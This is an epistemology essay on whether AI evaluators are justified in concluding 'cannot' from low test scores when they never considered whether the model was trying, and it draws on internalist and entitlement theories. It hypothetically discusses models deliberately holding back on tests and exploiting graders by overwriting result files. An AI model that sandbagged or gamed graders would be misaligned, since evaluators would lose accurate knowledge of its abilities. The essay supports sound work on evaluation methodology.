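# Whether assumptions that evaluators never held undermine what they conclude from AI tests

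## What an evaluation conclusion assumes, and what it is to hold an assumption

An AI evaluation is a test that people run on an AI model to learn something about it. Developers evaluate their models before release, and governments and customers run evaluations of their own. A test yields outputs, such as answers, computer code or a log of actions. Testers usually want to use these outputs to reach an evaluation conclusion, which is a claim about what the model can do or tends to do. The step from outputs to conclusion also depends on background assumptions, which are propositions outside the test data. Many of these assumptions never occur to anyone, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about whether a conclusion can still be justified in that case.

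Suppose a team gives a model 100 hard tasks, and the model completes three. The team concludes that the model cannot do work of this kind, but nobody on the team asked whether the model was trying.

Here, the model was "trying" if it applied whatever ability it has to the tasks. This definition requires no theory of machine minds. If the model stopped early, or gave a poor answer when it could have given a good one, it was not trying, whatever the cause.

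The inference has four parts: the outputs, which are 100 transcripts of what the model did; the scoring rule, which marks each transcript pass or fail and yields a score of three; the background assumption that the model was trying; and the conclusion that it cannot do such work. A model that lacks the ability and a model that has it but makes little effort can both score three, so more careful arithmetic on the score will not distinguish them.

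Besides its assumption about effort, the conclusion about "work of this kind" assumes that the 100 tasks represent the work the team cares about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standardised set. Testers can predict a similar rate on other questions from that set, but real work does not come from a standardised set.

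### "It can" and "it cannot"

The team needs different assumptions to draw conclusions from the three successes than from the 97 failures. To conclude from the successes that the model can do at least some of this work, the team would have to assume that the model had not seen the answers in its training data and had not exploited a fault in the grader, for instance by overwriting the file from which the grading program reads the result. The model's effort hardly matters to this conclusion, because a model that completes a task without trying hard has still completed it.

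To draw a conclusion from the failures, the team has to assume that they did not come from low effort or a poor test setup, such as a broken tool, too little time, or an answer format that the model could not follow. It does not have to assume that no answers leaked, because a leaked answer could only have raised the score.

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes. Concluding that it cannot is harder, because that claim covers every arrangement the team might have tried, including better instructions or more time, and the team tried only one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says that demonstrated success gives a lower bound on ability that testers know "for certain", which is too strong because a leaked answer also looks like a success.

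Cognitive scientists describe this gap with the terms performance and competence, which they trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can still fail out of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against inferring competence from success, and seldom against inferring incompetence from failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a slightly different complaint, which it credits to Harding and Sharadin, that evaluators blur the distinction in both directions.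 Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start with the more basic question of what people mean when they say that a model is able to do something.

Millière and Rathkopf call causes of failure other than missing competence "auxiliary factors", and some of their examples are close to the 100-task case. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't want to remove the mark. With language models, the clearest cases concern the setup. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received nothing. When he put a few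 worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same model did better on the same difficult mathematics and science questions when they let it generate more text before answering.

Psychologists at least have tools for checking whether people are trying. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists attention checks among the things human participants may get in a comparison with models, while the models get only the task.

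*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses inference to the best explanation to judge how much the possibility of such factors weakens a "cannot" conclusion. After a system fails, we may still credit it with the ability if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than a lack of ability. For example, the word "strawberry" may reach a model as three chunks of text, "str", "aw" and "berry". If the model then makes mistakes about the letters in the word, the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. On this account, the team's conclusion is a good one only if inability explains the 97 failures better than low effort does. The team never made that comparison because low effort never occurred to them as an explanation.

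### Believing an assumption and merely relying on it

The team could have believed that the model was trying without thinking about it. In philosophical usage, a person believes something when she takes it to be true. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes occurrent belief, which a person is actively considering, from dispositional or standing belief, which she has stored and can recall. An evaluator who learned last year that this model works steadily through long tasks has a standing belief about its effort, even while she is thinking only about scores.

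Tacit belief is harder to pin down. A person tacitly believes something if she has never considered it but would agree to it if asked, because it follows easily from things she already believes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Few people have ever considered this, but anyone who knows who he is would agree at once. If the team were asked whether the model was trying, one member might reply, "Of course it was trying, it was still retrying failed steps when the time ran out." Another might say that she would have to look. Only the first had a tacit belief. Others might say yes after a minute's thought, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no sharp line here, because how easily something follows from a person's beliefs is a matter of degree.

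The team's conduct does not settle the question either. On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, and the team did act as though the model was trying, since it concluded directly from a low score that the model "cannot" do the task. But a habit of reading low scores that way would produce the same conduct without any view about effort. The same entry describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents such a rule. Philosophers disagree about whether a comparable pattern in a person amounts to a belief. Surprise may be a better guide than conduct. Someone who is astonished to hear that the model was not trying probably believed that it was, while someone who says "I hadn't thought of that" probably had no belief on the matter.

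An evaluator holds an assumption if she believes it, either consciously or as a standing belief that guides her inference. An unheld assumption, which may be true or false, is one she does not believe, usually because she never considered it. Tacit beliefs are harder to classify. A proposition that merely follows from what she believes did not guide her inference, which is a reason to count it as unheld. Some philosophers would reply that she believed it all along, and if they are right, fewer assumptions are unheld than it seems.

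Acceptance differs from belief. To accept a proposition is to decide to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without believing that it is literally true. A person can also believe something without accepting it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Similarly, a careful evaluator could believe that the model tried and still test for effort before she signs off. The team in the earlier example neither accepted the assumption nor refused to, because it made no decision about it.

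### Having a good reason and using it

Epistemologists distinguish two senses of "justified". Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, credit Roderick Firth with introducing the distinction in 1978. On their definitions, a person has propositional justification to believe something if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it. If she also believes it, and connects her belief to those reasons in the appropriate way, her belief is doxastically justified.

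Suppose one member of the team read all 100 transcripts looking for formatting bugs. She saw the model repeatedly retry after errors but never considered whether it was trying. She has propositional justification for believing that it was, but she hasn't formed that belief. Graham observes in *Theorizing Justification* that a person may have plenty of evidence for something without having inquired into it. Suppose a colleague then asks her whether the model was trying, and she says yes. Her belief is doxastically justified if she bases it on the retries she saw, but not if she bases it on her admiration for the company that built the model, even though she still has good reasons for it.

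Turri, in *Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, illustrates the point with two jurors who have the same good reasons to think a defendant guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of those reasons, Miss Not out of mere suspicion. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons it is held for the basing relation, and they disagree about what it is. On causal accounts, reported by Silva and Oliveira, a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it. On doxastic accounts, the believer must think that the reason supports the belief, but the reason need not have caused it. An evaluator would then need a view on whether a score of three supports "cannot", and it is hard to see how she could have one while taking no stand on the model's effort. Cameron Gibbs has proposed a dispositional account for degrees of confidence, on which a person bases her confidence on something if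 she is disposed to revise it should that thing not hold. An evaluator might then base her conclusion partly on the model's effort without ever having thought about it, so long as she would revise the conclusion on learning that the model had not tried.

Basing a belief on the right evidence may not be enough to justify it, and may not even be necessary. In another of Turri's cases, a juror reasons from the right evidence, but only because she read in tea leaves that it pointed to guilt, and most readers will not want to call her belief justified. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015) challenges the idea that a justified belief must rest on an appropriate reason.

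A belief can also be justified without being knowledge. People can be justified in believing something false, as physicists of the late 1700s plausibly were about Newton's mechanics, but nobody can know something false. Even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Epistemic Justification*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock.

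### Four demands that "depends on" can express

People can mean very different things when they say that the team's conclusion "depends on" the assumption that the model was trying. *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a boiling kettle. The kettle gives someone justification for believing that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if she knows that it is water and that the air pressure is that of sea level. It gives her none if she knows that the kettle is on a high mountain or that it contains sulphuric acid.

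Is a cook in a harbour town justified in thinking that her boiling water is at about 100°C if she has never heard that pressure affects boiling? Read literally, the example implies that she is not, because she does not know that the pressure is right. But she does not know that it is wrong either, so a philosopher who requires less than knowledge could say that she is justified.

If she must believe the assumption, she fails, because she has no belief about the pressure. If she must have reasons that support it, she may well pass, since she knows that she lives by the sea, even if she has never used that knowledge for this purpose. If it is enough that she does not doubt the assumption, she passes easily. If the assumption only has to be true, her state of mind does not matter, and the answer depends on the actual air pressure in the kitchen. On this last reading, the pressure is an enabling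 condition, which must hold for the evidence to support the conclusion but is not part of that evidence.

"Doubt" is used here in the narrow sense defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person doubts a proposition if she disbelieves it, or if she has considered it and withholds belief. A person with no attitude toward the proposition does not doubt it, and nobody on the team doubted that the model was trying.

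The kettle example doesn't show which of the four demands matters, because a person who knows the pressure meets three of them at once. She believes something, it is true, and, on the traditional account, she has good reason to believe it. Philosophers who write about this kind of dependence separate the demands in different ways. The usual reading, according to the same entry, is that the evidence supports the conclusion only if the person has independent justification for believing or accepting the background information. Annalisa Coliva's variant requires that she assume it, whether or not she has justification. On some views, she need not believe it at all.

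The table compares five evaluators who have the same test record, in which the model completed three tasks out of 100. Each concludes that the model cannot do the work, but the comparison shows that an evaluator can meet one of the demands without meeting another. "Supported" means that the evaluator has evidence that the model was trying.

| Evaluator | Attitude to "the model was trying" | Believed? | Supported? | Free of doubt? | True? |
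|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Believes it, having seen the model retry after errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Believes it on a hunch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Never considered it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Never considered it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Edith | Considered it and withholds belief | No | No | No | Yes |

General scepticism aside, Ana's case is not in dispute, but Edith's is hard to defend. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls a condition a presupposition of an inquiry if anyone who doubts it beforehand is rationally committed to doubting the worth of the inquiry, however it turns out. The assumption that the model was trying meets this definition, and Edith drew her conclusion despite doubting it. A philosopher who requires only that the assumption be true would have to accept her conclusion, or else add that doubt can defeat a justification she would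 otherwise have had.

The other three are disputed. Ben has the belief that Carla lacks but no better grounds, so anyone who thinks he is better placed than she is must explain what an unfounded belief contributes. One could also think he is worse placed, because he has made a mistake and she hasn't. And Wright has argued that people can be entitled to trust some propositions without any evidence. If effort were one of these, the "no" in the table's support column would matter much less for Ben, Carla and Dev.

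The team in the original example is in either Carla's position or Dev's, and it cannot tell which from the score. Carla and Dev have the same data and used the same reasoning. Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on what a person can tell by reflection, will want to treat them alike. Externalists, who let it depend on how a belief actually connects with the world, can say that Carla is justified and Dev is not. The fact that Dev's assumption is false does not settle whether Dev is justified. Dev's conclusion could still be true, because a model can lack an ability and also fail to try, and even a false conclusion can be justified, as the case of the Newtonian physicists suggests.

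## The view that evaluators must hold the assumption and have reason for it

Carla and Dev never asked whether the model was trying before they concluded that it cannot do the work. Inferential internalists, the philosophers least likely to excuse them, hold that a person can justifiably draw a conclusion from evidence only if she has a justified belief that the evidence supports it. Töndury (2007), in *The Justification of Deductive Inference and the Rationality of Believing*, finds this idea implicit in many earlier philosophers, arguably including Hume and Russell. It stopped being orthodox in the 1980s, and Richard Fumerton and Laurence BonJour defended it explicitly in the 1990s.

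### Fumerton's principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* builds up the principle from two cases. In one, somebody predicts that Fred will die soon because Fred has an untreatable cancer, and then admits that the cancer is only a hunch. The prediction is unjustified because he has no reason to believe his own evidence. In the other, he bases the prediction on a short "lifeline" across Fred's palm. He can see the line perfectly well, but he has no reason to think that palm lines have anything to do with length of life. Together the cases suggest Fumerton's principle of inferential justification. A person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if:

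1. she is justified in believing E, and
2. she is justified in believing that E makes P probable.

In the 100-task example, E is the score of three and P is the claim that the model cannot do this kind of work. The team easily meets the first clause because it has the transcripts and the marks. It meets the second only if it is justified in believing that such a score makes P probable.

Neither clause mentions effort, and its role depends on what the evaluator's argument really was. Fumerton points out in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* that people usually cite only the most interesting part of their evidence. A man who reports a burglary mentions the broken window and the missing valuables, but not that his friends would never break in to borrow things or that glass rarely shatters by itself. He may not have these beliefs in mind, but they help explain why he is willing to conclude that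 someone robbed him.

If an evaluator reasoned in this way, as Ana and Ben did, "the model was trying" was one of her premises, and she needs justification for it under the first clause. Carla and Dev had no such belief. They argued directly from the score to the conclusion, so they need a justified belief that the score by itself makes inability probable. Carla could conceivably have one if she knew of 50 earlier models that had scored this low, and knew that nearly all of them still failed after months of further work. Her reason for trusting low scores would then involve no thought about effort. An evaluator who has neither a record like that nor a view about effort has little support for the second clause.

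The point about unstated premises also weakens the case for the second clause, as Fumerton admits. An astrologer who predicts that Susan is about to fall in love relies on more than her birth in December and the position of Jupiter. He also assumes that planets and human affairs go together in some regular way. He has no justification for this premise, so the first clause already explains what is wrong with his prediction. Fumerton keeps the second clause anyway, because some deductive arguments have no missing premise. If a person knows E, and E entails C, but she doesn't see that it does, Fumerton thinks it obvious that she is not justified in inferring C.

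Huemer (2002), in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, would drop the second clause. He argues that it leads to scepticism about inference, and that part of its appeal comes from a level confusion, which is roughly confusing what justifies a belief with what would justify someone in thinking that the belief is justified. He proposes instead that E must in fact make P probable. Palm reading then fails because palm lines don't predict how long people live.

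The palm-reading example doesn't show which of the two principles is right, because the palm reader has no reason to believe in the connection and the connection also doesn't exist. If short lifelines really did go with early death, through some undiscovered gene, the palm reader would meet Huemer's condition, yet his prediction would seem hardly more sensible. Huemer can agree, since he presents his condition only as necessary for justification, not as sufficient. But he would then have to explain what else the palm reader lacks, and Fumerton already has an explanation.

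Fumerton is less clear about whether a person must actually believe that E makes P probable or only needs good enough reason to believe it. "Justified in believing" can mean either. He faults the astrologer for lacking reason to believe in the connection, which is a matter of propositional justification. In the deductive case, he objects that the person fails to see the connection, which could happen even if she had all the reasons she needed to see it. The difference matters for the team member who read all 100 transcripts and saw the retries but never thought about effort, because she has reason to hold the belief but doesn't hold it.

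### Leite's argument from responsibility

In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Adam Leite argues that someone who believes something for a reason must also believe that the reason supports it, and must hold this further belief responsibly. He imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. When a visitor asks whether these are good evidence of moles, the man replies that he has no views on the matter. Leite thinks this reply is bizarre because anyone who offers a reason commits himself to its being a good one.

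An evaluator would sound just as odd if she said that the model cannot do the work because it scored three, but that she had no view on whether the score shows anything about ability. She would sound less odd if she only lacked a view on effort. Leite's example therefore gives good reason to think that she must believe her evidence supports her conclusion, but weaker reason to think that she must have a belief about everything that support depends on.

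His argument depends on how things look to the person reasoning. If she moves from evidence to a conclusion without taking the evidence to support it, then from her own point of view she is guessing. Even if her habit of making such moves is reliable, so that it is no accident when she is right, it would look like an accident to her. On Leite's account, believing responsibly means having done as much to find the truth as anyone could reasonably expect, for instance by gathering evidence carefully and not neglecting the evidence one has.

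He also draws a parallel with action. A woman leaving the table in a noisy restaurant tells her companion to finish her chocolate terrine. He doesn't hear her, and he eats it anyway. He has her permission, but he still acts badly, because he doesn't know he has it.

Carla resembles the companion. The model was trying, so her inference was in order, but she did not know this. However, the companion knows that people need permission to eat from someone else's plate, whereas Carla may not have realised that her inference needed anything more. She is closer to a diner who mistakes the terrine for his own, whom we blame only if he should have noticed whose it was.

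Leite (2008), in *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, comes closer to the evaluators' problem. A woman has just taken ibuprofen and expects her headache to lift. If ibuprofen did nothing for pain in people, having taken it would give her no reason to expect relief. Leite calls a circumstance like this a disenabling condition. If the woman considers this possibility, says she has no opinion about it, and still expects relief because of the pill, she is open to criticism. Leite's rule is that anyone who consciously bases a belief on evidence must justifiably believe that no disenabling condition obtains, but the rule covers only conditions that the person considers and recognises as disenabling.

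The restriction matters a lot here, because an unheld assumption is usually one that nobody considered. Edith breaks the rule and Carla doesn't, although they differ only in that Edith thought of a question Carla missed. An evaluator could therefore follow the rule by never asking what might be wrong with her test. Leite acknowledges that the rule is narrow, and grants that a person may also be at fault if she knows that some possibility would ruin her evidence but doesn't think of it at the time, because she has failed to apply what she knows.

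His earlier account of justification does not have this gap. In *On Justifying and Being Justified*, Leite (2004) proposes that being justified in a belief is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend it adequately when asked to in suitable circumstances. He argues against what he calls the Spectatorial Conception, on which all the facts that settle whether a belief is justified are in place before anyone tries to defend it. He holds that a person can make something her reason by sincerely offering it as one. The team member who read the transcripts could do that by citing the retries, but Carla could cite nothing, whether or not anyone asked her.

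### Achilles, the Tortoise and the 100 tasks

Critics of inferential internalism often appeal to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895, in a story about Achilles and the Tortoise. It works with any simple argument, including one that Leite uses for another purpose:

1. Achilles has two premises, that Xanthippe is a human being and that if she is a human being, she was born. He concludes that she was born.
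2. The Tortoise accepts both premises but will not yet accept the conclusion. He wants Achilles to write down that if both premises are true, then she was born.
3. Achilles writes this down as a third premise. The Tortoise accepts it too, but now he wants it in writing that if all three premises are true, then she was born.
4. Achilles adds this as a fourth premise, and the Tortoise makes the same request about the four.

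Achilles never reaches the conclusion, because whatever he writes down to justify the step from the premises to the conclusion becomes another premise, and the step from the longer list then also needs justifying.

James Van Cleve used this to argue against requirements like Fumerton's. If a person who infers Q from P must be justified in believing that P entails Q, she would also seem to need a justified belief that if P is true and P entails Q, then Q is true. She would then need another justified belief, and so on. He concluded that in some cases the right relation between premise and conclusion is enough, whether or not the person has any belief about it.

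Leite replies that the regress starts only if the belief that P supports Q has to be a premise. Achilles's mistake was to add it to the premises, as the Tortoise asked. A student checking a proof can easily tell the premises from the rules that permit each step, and opponents of the requirement need the same distinction. Suppose a team resolves not to report that a model "cannot" do something until it has determined that the score supports this. The policy is sensible and the team can follow it. But if "the score supports this" had to become another premise, the team would have to determine whether the enlarged set of premises supported the conclusion, add that as a premise too, and so on, so it would never report anything.

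The assumption about effort can now go into the argument, with everything written out:

1. The model completed three of the 100 tasks.
2. It was trying.
3. If a model tries and completes only three of these tasks, it probably cannot do such work.
4. If lines 1 to 3 are true, the model probably cannot do such work.

Line 4 is the kind of premise the Tortoise asks for. Someone who accepts the first three lines but hesitates over the fourth has a difficulty with reasoning itself, which more information about the model would not resolve. Line 2 concerns one model on one occasion, and the team might learn from the logs that it is false without casting doubt on any principle of reasoning. Removing line 2 also weakens the argument, while adding line 4 does not strengthen it. A critic can therefore insist on line 2 and still refuse to add line 4. Carroll's regress is a good reason not to demand every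 rule of inference as a premise, but it does not excuse an evaluator from having grounds for line 2, which is an empirical assumption.

Line 3 is harder to classify, and the two internalists disagree about lines of this kind. Both discuss someone who infers from red litmus paper that a solution is acidic. Fumerton treats the correlation between colour and acidity as an unstated premise. Leite treats the belief that red paper is good evidence of acid as the person's basis for considering the colour relevant, not as a premise. This difference matters little for the evaluator, who needs a justified belief linking scores to ability on either account.

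Requiring grounds for line 2 does start a different kind of regress. Ana's ground is that the model retried after errors, so she presumably needs a reason to think that retrying is a sign of effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fumerton's second clause multiplies such requirements. A person who infers P from E must be justified in believing that E makes P probable. If she infers that belief from F, she must also be justified in believing that F makes it probable, and so on without end. Foundationalists conclude that some beliefs must be justified without inference.

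Leite stops the regress differently. People believe that dropping a pencil is good evidence that it will fall. They have a great deal of background evidence for this belief, and the belief is sensitive to that evidence, but they never inferred it from any particular part of the evidence. He thinks such a belief can be justified, but only if the person has that background evidence. Ana's belief that retrying shows effort might be justified in the same way. But her background experience of effort probably comes mostly from people, and it is unclear how well that experience carries over to a language model.

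A more practical worry is that nobody could collect evidence for every assumption the evaluator might list. She also assumes that the tools worked, that the time limit was long enough, and that nobody mixed up the log files. These assumptions do not form a regress, because none of them generates the next. Leite's restriction to conditions that a person considers would keep the list short, but only by leaving out whatever the evaluator overlooked.

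### Blind reasoning

Paul Boghossian gave the regress another form in *Blind Reasoning* (2003). He asked how a person's belief that an argument is valid could help to justify her in drawing its conclusion. As Leite reports his answer, it could help only by way of a further argument:

1. This inference is valid.
2. If an inference is valid, anyone who knows this and is justified in believing the premises is justified in drawing the conclusion.
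3. I know this and I am justified in believing the premises, so I am justified in drawing the conclusion.

But this reasoning uses modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". If the original inference also used modus ponens, then the internalist has relied on the kind of inference she set out to explain. Boghossian concluded that people can be justified in following some rules of inference blindly, without first having a justified belief that the rules are good.

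Leite answers that Boghossian has misdescribed what the belief is for. When someone deliberates, she thinks about the evidence and what it indicates, and she need not think about herself or whether she is justified. An evaluator might reason that the score is evidence that the model cannot do the work, that nothing undermines this evidence, and that the model therefore cannot do it. Leite treats a justified belief that the evidence supports the conclusion as one condition of reasoning responsibly, so the belief doesn't have to produce justification through a second argument.

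Boghossian still has to explain why people may follow some rules blindly and not others. Schechter and Enoch's *Meaning and Justification* (2006) sets out his explanation, which appeals to the meanings of words. On this account, a person who was not disposed to use modus ponens could not have "if … then" thoughts, so nobody can blame her for using it. But this could also seem to excuse rules that someone had built into an invented word. To adapt Boghossian's examples, suppose a laboratory coined the word "subcapable". Its staff may call a model subcapable if it scores under five, and may infer that a subcapable model cannot do the work. Using the word would make the inference automatic but no better. Boghossian says that a responsible thinker would introduce such a word only in a conditional form, which lets her use the two rules together only if they never lead from truth to falsehood. To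 check this, the laboratory would soon have to ask whether low-scoring models had been trying.

Schechter and Enoch agree that thinkers need no explicit justification for their most basic rules, but they deny that meaning explains why. People can justifiably rely on memory, or infer the best explanation of what they observe, but no concept's meaning requires them to do either. Being blameless could show at most that a person may draw an inference, but sometimes she ought to draw it. They also argue that Boghossian's account depends mostly on his principles about blame. They propose instead that we are justified in using a basic method if we need it in order to succeed in a project that reason requires of us, such as explaining the world around us.

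None of this helps Carla much, because Boghossian and his critics are discussing basic methods, and inferring inability from a test score is a specialised technique that people have learned and could do without. Schechter and Enoch say that if a method of this kind is justified at all, its justification comes from more basic ones. Carla may be justified in using modus ponens without having any belief about it, and still need grounds for thinking that this model was trying.

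### Children, ordinary reasoners and tacit belief

A common objection to inferential internalism is that it over-intellectualises justification. A small child who hears the front door and concludes that her father is home has no beliefs about what supports what, and most adults do not stop to form any. Schechter and Enoch think that some children and animals justifiably rely on perception and memory without having the concepts to describe what they are doing. Robert Audi, whom Leite quotes as an opponent, holds that a child can have a justified belief that she could not defend, just as she can be good without being able to defend her character. William Alston likewise separates being justified, which is a state, from justifying, which is something people do.

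Leite concedes that very young children and most animals cannot meet his requirement. He sees no reason why a two-year-old or a dog should be able to have every kind of justification that an adult can have. Adults can weigh reasons and revise their beliefs, so we can fairly expect more of them. This is a good reply for evaluators, because their job is to say what a test shows. It is less convincing for ordinary adults, who can reflect on their reasons but rarely do.

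The internalist can say that the required belief need not be conscious. Leite asks only for a tacit belief, which a person can show by readily dismissing the contrary possibility once she considers it. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, he adds that conscious beliefs could not be enough. Someone who had only a conscious thought that her evidence supported the conclusion would need another thought to recognize that the first was relevant, and so on. At some point she must simply be able to see what is relevant to what. Töndury also holds that reasoning involves a dispositional attitude to the link between premises and conclusion, although he denies that a reasoner always needs prior justification for believing in the link.

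If being disposed to react in certain ways counts as holding an assumption, fewer evaluators are in Carla's position than it first seems. One evaluator might never have thought about whether the model was trying, but would have stopped at once if she had seen transcripts that broke off after one attempt. She arguably took the model to be trying, and her attitude was sensitive to the evidence. An evaluator who would have marked those transcripts as failures and moved on is in Carla's position.

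### Verdicts on the five evaluators

Ana is justified. She believes that the model was trying and she has evidence for it, so the only open question is how good a sign of effort the retries are.

Ben believes the assumption of effort but has no evidence for it, and on this view the belief alone does not justify his conclusion. Leite describes someone who tells the time by a watch that he has no good reason to think reliable. His belief about the time is open to criticism even if he sincerely trusts the watch, and Ben's conclusion is open to criticism in the same way. However, Leite allows that some beliefs may be in good standing by default, provided that they have a suitable connection with the truth. If the assumption of effort were one of these, Ben might be justified.

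Edith is not justified in her conclusion, because it depends on whether the model was trying, and she considered that question without forming a view. She is in much the same position as the person who has no opinion on whether ibuprofen works.

Internalist standards give different results in Carla's case. Under Fumerton's principle, she is unjustified unless she has independent reason to trust low scores. She does not break Leite's rule about disenabling conditions, because she never considered that the model might not be trying, though she may be at fault for not thinking of it. She fails the standard of *On Justifying and Being Justified*, because she could not defend her conclusion against the suggestion that the model wasn't trying.

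Dev fares no better than Carla, and under Fumerton's principle he fares no worse, because the principle requires a justified belief about the evidence and a justified belief can be false. If Dev had seen the same retries as Ana, he could have met both clauses even though the model was holding back. Leite also requires a reliable connection between the evidence and the truth. He describes a man from a community where everyone predicts the outcome of battles from tea leaves. The man is blameless, but the leaves give him no reason to believe anything about the battle. If the model holds back on every test of this kind, its scores are no better than tea leaves as a guide to what it cannot do, and Dev's conclusion is unwarranted however careful he was. If the model merely gave up early on this occasion, its lack of effort may be closer to what Leite calls a defeater, which cancels support the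 evidence would otherwise have given. Leite leaves open whether a reasoner has to believe that there are no defeaters.

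## The views that the assumption needs support, or only the absence of doubt

Inferential internalists fault Carla for having no view on whether her evidence supported her conclusion. Other philosophers care less about what she believed than about whether she had good reason to think that the model was trying, or at least no good reason to think that it wasn't. In the philosopher James Pryor's terms, a conservative about an assumption holds that the evidence supports the conclusion only if the person already has support for the assumption. A liberal holds that the evidence can support the conclusion without this, as long as the person has no reason to doubt the assumption.

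### Support that nobody has used

The same evidence can support different conclusions, depending on what else a person has reason to believe. Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, imagines waking up to a brightness outside his bedroom window. It could be a setting full moon or the headlight of a stationary car, and which he should believe may depend on what he knows about the lunar cycle and the position of his bedroom. Wright calls this information-dependence. The team's score of three is also information-dependent. It is good evidence that the model lacks the ability if the team has reason to think the model was trying, but poor evidence if the team has reason to think it gave up early.

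Luca Moretti and Tommaso Piazza write in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the transmission of justification that most philosophers in this debate are discussing propositional justification, which does not require belief. "Information" in this sense need not be something a person believes, so a conservative can ask whether the team has reason to believe that the model was trying, without asking whether anyone does believe it.

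This fits the way people reason from unstated premises, which logicians call enthymematic inference. Suppose a woman asks Smith the time. He glances at his watch and says "eight o'clock", and she concludes that it is eight. Her conclusion depends on Smith telling the truth. She probably never thought about that, but she may have years of evidence that he is honest.

It is less clear what makes something an unstated premise of a person's reasoning. Wright, in *Replies Part IV*, suggests as a first approximation that an unstated premise is information that would justify the conclusion when added to the stated premises, and without which the conclusion would be unjustified. By this definition, "the model was trying" could be a premise of Carla's argument even though it never crossed her mind. In a footnote, Wright considers a second version, in which the thinker must take her conclusion to need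 the premise's support and to have it. Under that version, Ana and perhaps Ben would have the premise, but Carla would not. A conservative who wants to say anything about assumptions that a thinker never held needs something like the first version.

The team member who read all 100 transcripts does well by this standard. The retries she saw give her propositional justification for concluding that the model cannot do the work, but perhaps not doxastic justification, because she never used them to reach that conclusion. Carla never saw any retries, so she doesn't have even this unused support.

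### What a test takes for granted

Wright has a general account of which assumptions need support. He defines a cognitive project as a question together with a procedure for answering it. Looking outside to find out the weather is one project, and reading yesterday's forecast in a windowless room to find out is another. An assumption is a presupposition of a project if anyone who doubts it must also doubt the project's worth, whatever its result. Wright includes "whatever its result" because a person who is already sure of the answer will distrust any result that conflicts with it, and without the qualification that answer would count as a presupposition of the project.

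Effort is a presupposition only when the team uses the tasks to find out what the model cannot do, since a success shows that the model can do the task however little it tried. In later work Wright prefers the term "authenticity-condition", because it is an open question whether people presuppose such things in ordinary inquiry. Carla's case supports his caution, since her test depended on a condition that she did not psychologically presuppose.

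Wright's example of a project is measuring a garden water tank with a tape measure and multiplying the sides to get its capacity. The tape must be accurate and not stretch, the tank must be roughly rectangular, and the person measuring must have a steady hand. If several measurements of one edge disagree, she has reason to doubt at least one of these conditions. If they agree, she has some evidence that the tape is stable, provided the edge was stable too. Each check relies on another condition that she hasn't checked, and Wright concludes that measuring cannot make her more confident that all the conditions were met. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement*, by Wright and Davies (2004), he says she should not trust a measurement more than she has independent reason to trust that she measured properly.

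Evaluators are in the same position. A strange pattern of scores, such as failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones, could give them reason to doubt that the model was trying. But a low score alone gives them no reason to believe that it was. They should be no more confident that the model can't do the tasks than they have reason to be that nothing else explains its failures.

If every presupposition needs evidence, conservatism threatens to make justification impossible. Collecting that evidence is a further project with its own presuppositions, which need evidence too. Wright introduced entitlement to stop this regress.

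### Entitlement

An entitlement is a right to trust a proposition without evidence. Someone with this right cannot be rationally criticized for accepting the proposition, even if nobody has ever done anything to establish it. Wright's examples are very general, such as that there is a material world and that other people have minds. Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, trace the notion to Wright and to Tyler Burge, who distinguished entitlement from justification in 1993. Burge uses the word somewhat differently from Wright.

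Wright sets two conditions for being entitled to a presupposition of a project. First, there must be no sufficient reason to think it false. Pedersen also gives this condition in *Entitlements, good and bad*. Second, any attempt to justify the presupposition must rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure and would need justifying in turn, without end.

A person can have an entitlement without knowing it. Wright compares it to a moral right, which someone can have and act on without any concept of rights. A small child who trusts her eyes is acting within her epistemic rights, even though she couldn't explain what they are. If Carla were entitled to assume effort, it would not matter that she never thought about it.

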